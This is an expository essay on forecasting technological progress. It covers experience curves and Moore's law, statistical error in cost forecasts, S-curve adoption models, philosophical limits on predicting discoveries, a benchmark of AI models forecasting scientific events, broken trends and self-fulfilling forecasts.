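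In practice the two are hard to tell apart, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *r*, so that *Z* = *Z*₀ × e^(*rt*). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

*p* = *c* × *Z*₀^*ω* × e^(*ωrt*)

This is Moore's law with *μ* = *ωr*. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year. The same costs will fit both Moore's law when plotted against time and Wright's law when plotted against production, perfectly in each case.

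Ups and downs in annual production do little to help distinguish the laws, because cumulative production smooths out these changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derived an approximate formula for this effect in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* If annual production grows by 10% a year on average and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points.

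Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They scored each law on hindcasts from many starting years. They also tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law in which cost depends on annual output, and two laws that combine different causes.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One combined law, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. With such short series, an extra parameter can easily fit noise.

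They also challenged the belief that computing is special. They quoted Bill Gates, who called exponential improvement "rare" and thought information technology had misled people about it. In their data, computer hardware improved faster than most products, but the costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines also followed Moore's law, at slower rates. On this evidence, computing follows the same form of trend as other improving technologies but improves faster.

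Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a different statistical method. Wright's law did only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare. Even this small advantage depended on giving Wright's law the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

Their solar data show how closely the laws can agree. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the price of solar modules by about 23%, and production doubled roughly every 2.2 years. Multiplying *ω* by *r* gives a yearly change of −0.1209 in the logarithm of the price, while estimating the change directly from prices gives −0.1213.

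Wright's law also requires production figures from before the records begin, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. For products whose output barely grows, this estimate can largely determine the result. Their figures for American milk imply that costs fall 83% with each doubling of cumulative production. At milk's growth rate, one doubling would take about a century, so the 83% figure is of little use for describing how dairy farmers learn.

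The choice of law matters most when someone plans to change production. Suppose a subsidy in the earlier example makes cumulative production double every year instead of every two. Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall by 20% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%. If production stops, Wright's law predicts no further fall.

There are few clean historical tests of these cases, because output rarely fell much in the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied. Lower costs can also raise production, since cheaper products attract more buyers. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They conclude that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not. Wright's law therefore projects costs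 for an assumed path of production, but its value for judging a subsidy depends on whether added production causes costs to fall, which these hindcasts do not test.

### How the errors add up

A forecaster who uses Moore's law must decide what to do when the latest price is off the trend. Suppose a solar panel should cost $1.00 according to its trend, but a shortage of silicon has raised the price to $1.20. The forecaster can fit a line through all past prices and assume the price will soon return to it, or start from $1.20 and apply the usual yearly fall.

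Nagy and colleagues based their forecasts on fitted lines. Rising material costs had recently pushed solar electricity prices above the line, so their solar forecast began with a sharp drop. Across their data, this approach produced large errors even in short-term forecasts. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price and found this more accurate on average, especially for the near future.

The random process that they assumed for every technology is called a random walk with drift:

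*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, and the drift *μ* is the average yearly change in *y*. The shock *n*(*t*) is a random change whose typical size is the volatility *K*. Shocks don't tend to reverse, so a cost that rises above its old trend stays above it unless later shocks happen to bring it down.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes in log cost and extends it *τ* years ahead. That average equals the difference between the latest log cost and the log cost *m* years earlier, divided by *m*, because the log costs in between cancel out. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

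New shocks will arrive in each of the next *τ* years. If they are independent, their variances add up to a mean squared error of *τ* × *K*². This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.

The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. It is the average of *m* past yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same error every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large, which adds *τ*² × *K*²/*m* to the expected squared error.

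Forecasters also have to estimate the volatility from the same *m* changes. A short sample may happen to look calm, which makes later errors look very large by comparison. Allowing for this, the expected squared error in units of the estimated yearly volatility is

((*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3)) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, this gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. With 16 past changes it gives about 1.15 × (10 + 6.25), or roughly 19. The table lists values for other horizons.

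| Horizon | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes | Drift and volatility known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 20 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 10 years | 60 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 years | 200 | 52 | 34 | 20 |

New shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally to forecast error when the horizon, *τ*, is as long as the past record, *m*. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead from five years of data therefore mainly needs a longer record.

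The formula also implies that the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon at short horizons and in proportion to the horizon at long ones. The error has no upper limit, unlike the error in a weather forecast, and no fixed doubling time.

### Testing the formula on past prices

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series, including series for chemicals, foods, household goods, energy technologies and computer hardware. They dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including those for nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and corn.

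For each of the remaining 53 technologies, they took six consecutive years of costs, which contain five yearly changes, and used them to forecast the cost in every later year of the series. They repeated this, moving the six-year window forward one year at a time. This gave 8,212 possible hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

These thousands of hindcasts were not independent tests, because forecasts made in neighbouring years use most of the same data. Long series also supply far more hindcasts than short ones. The 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the possible hindcasts, and the eight-year series for sorbitol, a sweetener, for only three. Farmer and Lafond found a similar pattern when they gave each technology equal weight. To allow for the overlaps, they also simulated many artificial data sets of the same size and checked whether the real errors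 fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlated shocks. In their revised model, each year's cost change includes a new shock plus a fraction *θ* of the previous year's shock. With *θ* at 0.63, a shock that raises the log cost by 0.10 this year adds another 0.063 next year. Consecutive shocks then cancel out less often, and at long horizons the expected squared error increases by a factor of about

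(1 + 0.63)² ÷ (1 + 0.63²) ≈ 1.9

Some of this correlation may come from recording prices as yearly averages. If a price jumps in July and stays there, that year's average rises by half the jump and the next year's average rises by the other half, so a single jump looks like two increases in a row.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost series, it averaged only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. They thought the true correlation probably varies between technologies, but their series were too short to estimate it for each one. The 0.63 is best understood as a correction that makes the error ranges wide enough, and it may compensate for other faults in the model.

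The test of longer records gave more direct support. As Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts for a technology with constant drift and volatility. Old data would have helped less if trends had changed often. Some trends did break, and the measured errors include those cases.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. The rate of improvement accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, while that of solar modules fell by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15. A forecaster would therefore be less certain about the future cost of a transistor than about that of a solar module, but more confident that it will fall, because the yearly fall for transistors is about twice their volatility,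 while for solar modules it is smaller than their volatility.

The data limit how far these results apply. Farmer and Lafond included whatever series they could find, and many came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book on chemicals and other products. Units were also hard to compare over time. A television set bought in 1970 is a different product from one bought in 1950, so its price alone understates the progress. A few series recorded prices, which can change with profit margins even when production costs don't. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would reduce the errors.

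Dropping the 13 technologies probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster partway through a series could not have known whether the improvement would last. Their results barely changed when they repeated the test with a random half of the 53 technologies removed, but the 13 were never among those 53, so this doesn't rule out a bias from excluding them. The formula therefore applies to a technology only if it keeps improving, which is part of what a forecaster wants to know.

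Among the improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence that even these technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, but they had fewer technologies to test.

### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year, and a volatility of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is

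$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

The uncertainty calculation starts with 17 + 17² ÷ 33, or about 25.8. Correcting for correlated shocks raises this to about 47.4. Multiplying the square root, 6.9, by the volatility of 0.15 gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 in the logarithm of the price.

The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if shocks and errors in the trend cancelled out the whole expected fall of 1.7. That fall is about 1.65 standard deviations, so the probability of this happening is about 5%. The 95% range for the 2030 price is about $0.02 to $1.13 per watt. The correction for correlated shocks matters a lot for judging the worst case, because without it the probability of no fall would be only about 1.3%.

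They used the same method to compare solar modules with a rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no price trend. The chance that solar would be cheaper reaches 50% when the expected fall in its price has closed the gap, which takes ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 years, until about 2024. If the rival's price is more volatile, the outcome is less certain both before and after that date, but the date doesn't change.

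Solar prices have since fallen faster than the median forecast. By 2024, overcapacity in China had driven export prices down to roughly $0.10 per watt, or about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. The model's median for 2024 is $0.27, with only about a 5% probability of a price of $0.08 or less. This comparison probably exaggerates the error, because Farmer and Lafond's series recorded average selling prices, and buyers in countries with tariffs on Chinese modules paid much more. The low price was still within the model's 95% range, but one result is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

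The forecast covers only solar modules. A household or power company also pays for land, wiring, installation and perhaps storage, and Farmer and Lafond lacked consistent historical data on those costs. Even an accurate module forecast could therefore mislead readers about what solar electricity will cost.

### Forecasting adoption with S-curves

Costs can keep falling for decades, but adoption has a ceiling. Once nearly every household owns a refrigerator, sales can't keep growing as they did before. Forecasters therefore often model adoption with an S-curve, of which the simplest is the logistic curve:

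*Y*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*Y* is the level of adoption, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (*Technological progress at national level*, 2025) studied 27 technology data sets and found that this curve is a simple and robust description of how technologies spread within countries.

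The difficulty is that early data contain little information about the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost the same as ordinary exponential growth:

*Y*(*t*) ≈ *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

Doubling *L* and moving *t*₀ later by ln 2 ÷ *k* years leaves this expression unchanged. If *k* is 0.3, the delay is only 2.3 years. Two technologies could therefore have nearly identical sales so far, even though one will eventually reach twice as many people.

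Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, showed that standard ways of fitting these curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. He simulated 10,000 logistic curves with random noise and a known ceiling, then estimated the ceiling from the early part of each curve. When adoption had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the correct value. The bias lasted until adoption reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling, but estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout.

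The 40% figure depends partly on the fitting method, which matched the type of noise in the simulation. A common alternative, non-linear least squares, gave a median estimate of about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The average of such estimates is far too high because a few of them are enormous.

Wagenvoort links the bias to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His simulations offer a possible reason for the long-run underestimates but don't explain the short-run overestimates.

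He also proposes a correction. The forecaster fits a curve, simulates many new curves with the same growth rate and noise, and fits those in the same way. If the fitted ceilings average 40% of the true ones, the forecaster divides the original estimate by 0.4, so an estimated ceiling of 400 million users would become 1 billion. In the simulations, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true value even at 5% adoption.

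The correction requires the forecaster to know what type of noise affects the data, and it works poorly when the data are few and noisy. As an illustration, Wagenvoort applied it to solar power and got about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

In a larger study, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested S-curve forecasts on historical records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They used the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a slightly lopsided S-curve that takes longer to level off than to rise. In the version described in Wagenvoort's thesis, growth is fastest at about 46% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a symmetric S-curve.

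Their method produces a range of forecasts for each technology. It starts with broad assumptions about the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise, finds many curves compatible with the data so far, and extends each into the future. In hindcasts, the central forecast was typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when it was made at 5% adoption, decades ahead.

That is an impressive result for such an early stage, but the hindcasts measure only how well the method predicts the path of technologies that become established. For the thesis, Wagenvoort used only data that covered a complete S-curve, and removed periods of decline and some outliers. A forecaster looking at a new product doesn't know whether it will complete its S-curve or disappear after a few years.

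Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range runs from 18 to 290, a factor of about 16. They argue that even the most optimistic major energy scenarios expect too little solar power. The median supports that view, but the range also includes futures with only about a fifth of the median amount of solar power.

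Such a range depends heavily on the method's assumptions. Wagenvoort's thesis, also from 2026, gives a similar median of about 80 but a wider range, from 13 to 470. Its method initially assumes that the most likely ceiling for every technology is 36 times current adoption, then adjusts this using the data. It also models each technology separately, without competition between them. At 290 petawatt-hours, solar power alone would supply more than three times today's useful energy, so the upper end of the range requires energy demand to grow enormously. Someone who doubts that demand will grow so much has good reason to expect a lower maximum.

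Even an accurate curve doesn't explain why a technology grows. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues for treating S-curves as observed regularities rather than universal laws, since politics and chance also affect how a technology spreads. He warns against confidently fitting a curve while a technology is still new, and against confusing total stocks, annual additions and market shares. In Wagenvoort's figures for 2024, for example, electric cars made up about 20% of new car sales but only about 5% of the cars on the road, so a forecaster would place them at quite different points on their S-curve depending on which figure she used.

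## Can new ideas and broken trends be forecast?

A forecaster who extends a cost trend or an S-curve assumes that people will keep having useful ideas, without knowing what those ideas will be. Karl Popper argued that it is logically impossible to know them in advance. If he was right, technology may well differ in kind from the weather, because a storm doesn't depend on what people discover. Trends can also break, and the causes of a break may be as hard to foresee as an invention.

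### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to derive the future of society from laws of history. As the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* relates, he gave it in five steps, of which three matter here:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
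2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Knowledge clearly influences history, but the extent varies. A household can buy a washing machine without anyone discovering anything, but the first commercial fusion power station will require much new knowledge. Popper said that his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that growing knowledge affects the outcome, and he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A projection of solar prices for a given path of production has that form, though it also assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements.

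The weak point in Popper's argument is his claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. He reasoned that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but nobody knows now, then nobody knows it now. But someone may still correctly predict what scientists will come to accept. The essay agrees that unexpected discoveries will probably shape the future, but it bases this on experience and holds that Popper's logic doesn't establish it.

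A discovery can sometimes be forecast when an existing theory implies it. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of three unknown elements. Chemists found gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, with properties close to those he had described, though he could not predict when they would be found.

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine could predict its own answer only by doing the calculation that produces it, so the prediction would come too late. Popper applied this to societies as well as single machines. But the proof concerns exact predictions. A student doing a long sum can estimate that the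 answer will be around 400 and that the work will take her two minutes, even though she can't know the exact answer until she finishes.

The argument also doesn't establish that history is unpredictable, even if future knowledge is. As Mises Wire points out, it shows at most that nobody can know all the important developments to come. Some may still be predictable.

### The invention of the wheel

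The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and realizes he has just invented it. Anyone who predicts a new concept in enough detail has already thought of it.

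MacIntyre applied this only to radically new concepts. He excluded Jules Verne's flying machines because anyone familiar with birds and machines could combine the two ideas. This restriction protects the thesis from obvious counterexamples but makes it hard to test, because a defender can dismiss any correctly predicted invention as not radical enough. Even the wheel might not qualify as radically new, since one could describe it as a slice of a rolling log with a pole through the middle.

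A forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does. "Someone will find a way to move this stone with half as many people" doesn't mention a wheel, but the invention of the wheel could make it true. Most technology forecasts have this form. They give a price per watt or a task that a machine will perform, without specifying how it will be achieved.

MacIntyre's second argument came from mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that no computer program could predict which open problems mathematicians will solve in the next ten years, even if it had to name only some of them. This doesn't follow, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. A program could still be right about some statements, or right 80% of the time,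 and forecasters don't claim more than that.

### Why a total can be regular when its parts are not

MacIntyre himself accepted that human life has predictable elements, and the teaching outline *After Virtue, 3rd edition* lists statistical regularities among them. Cost trends may be one such regularity. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs were informative, although they acknowledged that forecasting innovation might seem a contradiction in terms. Their forecasts did not use the reasons why a technology's costs rose or fell in a given year, which they acknowledged are particular to each technology.

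Suppose 100 teams are trying to make a product cheaper. Each has a 10% chance per year of finding an improvement, and each improvement cuts the cost by about 1%. On average they find ten a year. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

In most years the cost therefore falls by 7 to 13%, although nobody can say which teams will succeed or what they will find.

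Shared influences weaken this regularity, as they weaken Kurzweil's comparison of technology with a gas. If the correlation between any two teams' results is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to

√(9 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.9

which is about as large as the average itself. Even a modest shared influence can therefore undo most of the benefit of having many teams.

The improvements also have to be small. Suppose progress depends on a single breakthrough, with a 10% chance of arriving each year. It has about a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and a one in eight chance of taking more than twenty. Extrapolating a trend won't narrow this range. Seismologists can at least estimate the yearly chance of a large earthquake from earlier ones, but for an invention that happens only once, forecasters have to base the 10% on something other than past occurrences.

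One reason to expect a goal to be reached, even when each known method looks doubtful, is that people can try several. The writer Gwern makes this point in *Technology Forecasting*. Critics often treat a technology as a chain in which every step must work. If a project has five necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole project has a chance of only 0.8⁵, or 33%. But if engineers have five independent ways of reaching the goal, each with only a 20% chance, at least one will succeed with a probability of

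1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Gwern's examples include the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at once, and human flight, which inventors achieved with balloons, propellers and rockets after failing to copy birds. These are successes, so they can't show how often having several methods to try leads to success. Physicists have tried several designs for fusion reactors since the 1950s, and none has yet produced commercial electricity. The designs share difficulties, such as keeping the fuel hot enough for long enough, so their failures are not independent.

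Gwern also contrasts two ways of producing human genomes with chosen traits. The first, repeated selection among embryos, requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there may be only one workable way to do that. The second is to build the genome chemically, and chemists have many ways to join the pieces. Gwern expects the chemical approach to arrive first, although embryo selection had a big head start. This forecast doesn't require knowing which chemical method will succeed.

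Popper and MacIntyre are therefore only partly right. People can often forecast a total, and sometimes whether a goal is achievable, without knowing how anyone will achieve it. They usually can't predict what a particular discovery will be unless existing theory implies it, and they have little basis for predicting when it will happen.

### Asking AI systems to forecast discoveries

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events in eight disciplines that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six AI models whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, which of several methods would achieve it, how the models would solve the problem themselves, and in which month the result would appear.

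The models were best at choosing the method. On events after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the yes-or-no questions, no model scored above 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, five of them by about 9 to 36 months and the sixth by about 5 months.

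One question about opioid painkillers asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that drugs acting in a particular way on the opioid receptor strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. In a separate prediction, it gave November 2029 as the date of the finding. The finding appeared in December 2025.

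The yes-or-no scores don't support the conclusion that discoveries are unpredictable. Four of the models also answered questions about events from before their training data ended, and they did no better on those, with accuracy differing by at most five percentage points between the two periods. The unpredictability of the future evidently can't explain why a model fails to recognize a result that has already been published. The model may not have learned about the result, or it may have trouble telling real claims from the altered versions that the researchers used as false ones.

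The forecast dates may also look late because every real advance in the test had happened by March 2026, which leaves out advances that seemed equally likely but didn't arrive. Suppose each of 100 possible discoveries is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A sensible forecaster would predict "five years" for all of them. If a tester collects only the discoveries made in the first two years, the forecasts will look four years late on average, although the forecaster made no mistake.

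The date scores also suggest that models did better if they tended to name early dates. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had similar training cutoffs, but LLaMA 3.3's dates averaged July 2025 and scored best of the six models, while GPT-4o's averaged February 2028 and scored worst. LLaMA 3.3 was the weakest at choosing methods, so its success with dates probably doesn't reflect a better understanding of the science.

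Success on such a test is more informative than failure. If a model reliably picks the right method before anyone has published it, existing knowledge must contain some clue to it. GPT-5.4's score of 79% is evidence of this. However, the model chose from a list of options, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and human reviewers found faults in about one in seven of a sample of the questions. Without a list, GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well its proposals matched the methods that scientists used. The models' proposals scored higher for feasibility, between 4.8 and 6.0. We would expect this gap if many problems have several workable solutions and the researchers happened to use a different one.

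For a sample of 500 events, Wu and colleagues also let the models search for information from before the cutoff. This improved their forecasts, but large errors remained. These results don't rule out more accurate forecasts from a better model or a team of specialists.

### Three broken trends

Regular totals are useful only while the process behind them stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, after which the old trend no longer holds. A break can speed up a trend, as seems to have happened in AI since 2024, but the best-known breaks are slowdowns.

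A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes per second. An early Intel Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz at the end of 2004, an increase of roughly 40% a year. At that rate, processors would have reached about 110 gigahertz by 2014. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz.

The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when switching is roughly proportional to

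*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor *k*. Its capacitance falls by *k* and the square of its voltage by *k*², while it can switch *k* times as fast. Its power therefore falls by *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip gets faster without producing more heat per square centimetre.

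By about 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage at this pace, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays fixed, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces, so fitting *k*² times as many into each square centimetre multiplies the heat there by *k*². With a typical *k* of 1.4, the heat doubles in each generation. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Extending the earlier trends over the next decade would have predicted the number of transistors well but overestimated clock speed by a factor of more than 20.

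The trend in American nuclear construction costs reversed without the technology reaching any physical limit. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that costs per unit of capacity fell as small demonstration reactors gave way to commercial ones, then rose severalfold for plants begun from the late 1960s. Costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, after which new safety requirements delayed many unfinished plants. The two reactors completed in 2023 and 2024 at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

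Experts were slow to recognize the change. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs had fallen in South Korea. The physics of fission is the same in both countries, so the difference must come largely from how each country designed, regulated and built its plants.

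The third case is a forecast of the whole energy system. In 1979 Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, modelled energy sources as rivals that replace one another over time. If a source has a share *F* of the market, they assumed that while it is growing or declining

ln(*F* ÷ (1 − *F*)) = *a* + *bt*

where *t* is time and *a* and *b* are constants for each source. This is a logistic curve, and on a suitable scale it becomes a straight line. Wood, coal, oil and gas had followed such lines well for about a century. Marchetti thought the regularity so strong that society seemed to follow a schedule of its own, which wars and depressions barely disturbed.

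The equation leaves little room for a fuel's market share to change direction. A fuel that falls from 50% to 25% of the market in 30 years must fall to 10% in the next 30 and to under 4% in the 30 after that. The two researchers' curves showed coal becoming a minor fuel early in the twenty-first century while nuclear power kept gaining. In fact, coal supplied about a quarter of the world's energy in 1973 and still did so in 2023, largely because of China's growth. Nuclear power's share peaked at around 6% near the turn of the century and then declined. The equation had fit a century of data well, but that fit depended on the conditions of the time, including which countries were industrializing and which fuels they had.

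### How much damage a break does, and how soon it shows

A break in a trend adds a predictable amount to the forecast error. If the yearly drift in the logarithm of a cost changes by *δ* just after the forecast, the extra error after *τ* years is *δ* × *τ*. Suppose solar prices, which had been falling by 0.10 a year on this scale, stopped falling. After ten years the extra error would be 1.0, so the price would be 2.7 times the forecast. But in Farmer and Lafond's model, the ordinary standard deviation for a ten-year solar forecast is about 0.7. Even a complete halt would therefore look like a fairly unlucky outcome, which helps explain why breaks in their data did not overwhelm the forecasts.

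For the same reason, breaks in noisy trends are hard to notice. With volatility *K*, the average change over *n* years has an error of about *K* ÷ √*n*. A forecaster who wants the change in drift to be twice that error must wait about

*n* = (2*K* ÷ *δ*)²

years. For a halt in solar prices, with *K* at 0.15, this gives nine years. For a halt in the falling cost of transistors, with *K* at 0.24 and *δ* at 0.50, it gives about one. Correlated shocks make the wait longer. Solar prices stalled for several years in the mid-2000s, when silicon was scarce, and then fell steeply. Anyone who had declared the trend over would have missed the fall.

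### Changes of regime in physical systems

Trends in physical systems also break. At the end of a cold period called the Younger Dryas, about 11,700 years ago, Greenland warmed by roughly 10°C, much of it within decades. Oklahoma had about two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year before 2009, and about 900 in 2015, after oil and gas companies pumped large volumes of wastewater underground. A seismologist who forecast the 2015 rate from earlier decades would have made the same kind of error as someone who extended the trend in clock speeds.

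Breaks therefore don't separate technology from physical systems. It matters more whether the forecaster has a theory that still holds after the break. The equations of motion apply to a warm atmosphere as well as a cold one, so climate scientists can simulate conditions that no instrument has recorded. They still disagree about whether and when some large changes will occur, such as a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Someone who extends a cost curve has no such theory. But engineers had one for transistors, since the equation for power explains both why clock speeds rose and why they stopped rising.

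Designers had some warning from that theory. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, pointed out that if current trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. Designers could tell from this that something had to change within a few years, but not whether they would find better cooling, a new kind of transistor or a different way of using the chip.

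Other warnings about chips were false alarms. Engineers repeatedly predicted that manufacturers wouldn't be able to use light to print features smaller than about one micrometre, and manufacturers repeatedly found ways to do it. Gwern distinguishes a whole goal from one way of reaching it. A thermodynamic limit on the goal itself is good evidence that nobody will pass that limit, but a limit on one component may only lead people to replace the component, as they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Gwern also suggests that a long exponential trend may consist of many S-curves, each for a different technology, so showing that the current one is about to level off doesn't show that the trend will end.

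Even a firm limit gives only the latest date a trend can end. A solar cell made from one light-absorbing material can convert at most about 33% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. If commercial panels are 23% efficient and their efficiency grows by a compound 2% a year, they would reach that limit in about 18 years, but cost could stop the improvement much sooner. The limit doesn't apply to cells that stack two materials absorbing different colours of light, and the best of these have already passed 34% in the laboratory.

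## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A storm follows the same path whether or not anyone publishes a forecast of it. Companies, investors and governments may act differently after reading a technology forecast, which can change the outcome. This effect, known as reflexivity, is a better reason to treat technology as a separate case than the persistence of Moore's law.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, and so would invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). He thought this reflexivity affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about natural events.

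### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) explains one form of reflexivity with a story about an invented bank. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out much of their money and can't repay everyone at once. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw, and within two days the bank fails. People who believed the rumour then take the failure as proof that they were right.

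Merton required a self-fulfilling prophecy to start with a false belief. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, prefers to ask whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what caused the outcome. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

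His review of the evidence weakens Merton's example. Bank runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed differed financially from the survivors before the panic. A plausible story about a self-fulfilling belief therefore isn't enough to show that the belief caused the outcome.

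Experiments provide better evidence. In one that Biggs describes, researchers secretly inverted the popularity rankings on a music website. Songs that users wrongly believed to be popular gained downloads, and songs they wrongly believed to be unpopular lost them. The effect was large, but the quality of the songs limited it, and over time the very best songs rose again.

Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits.

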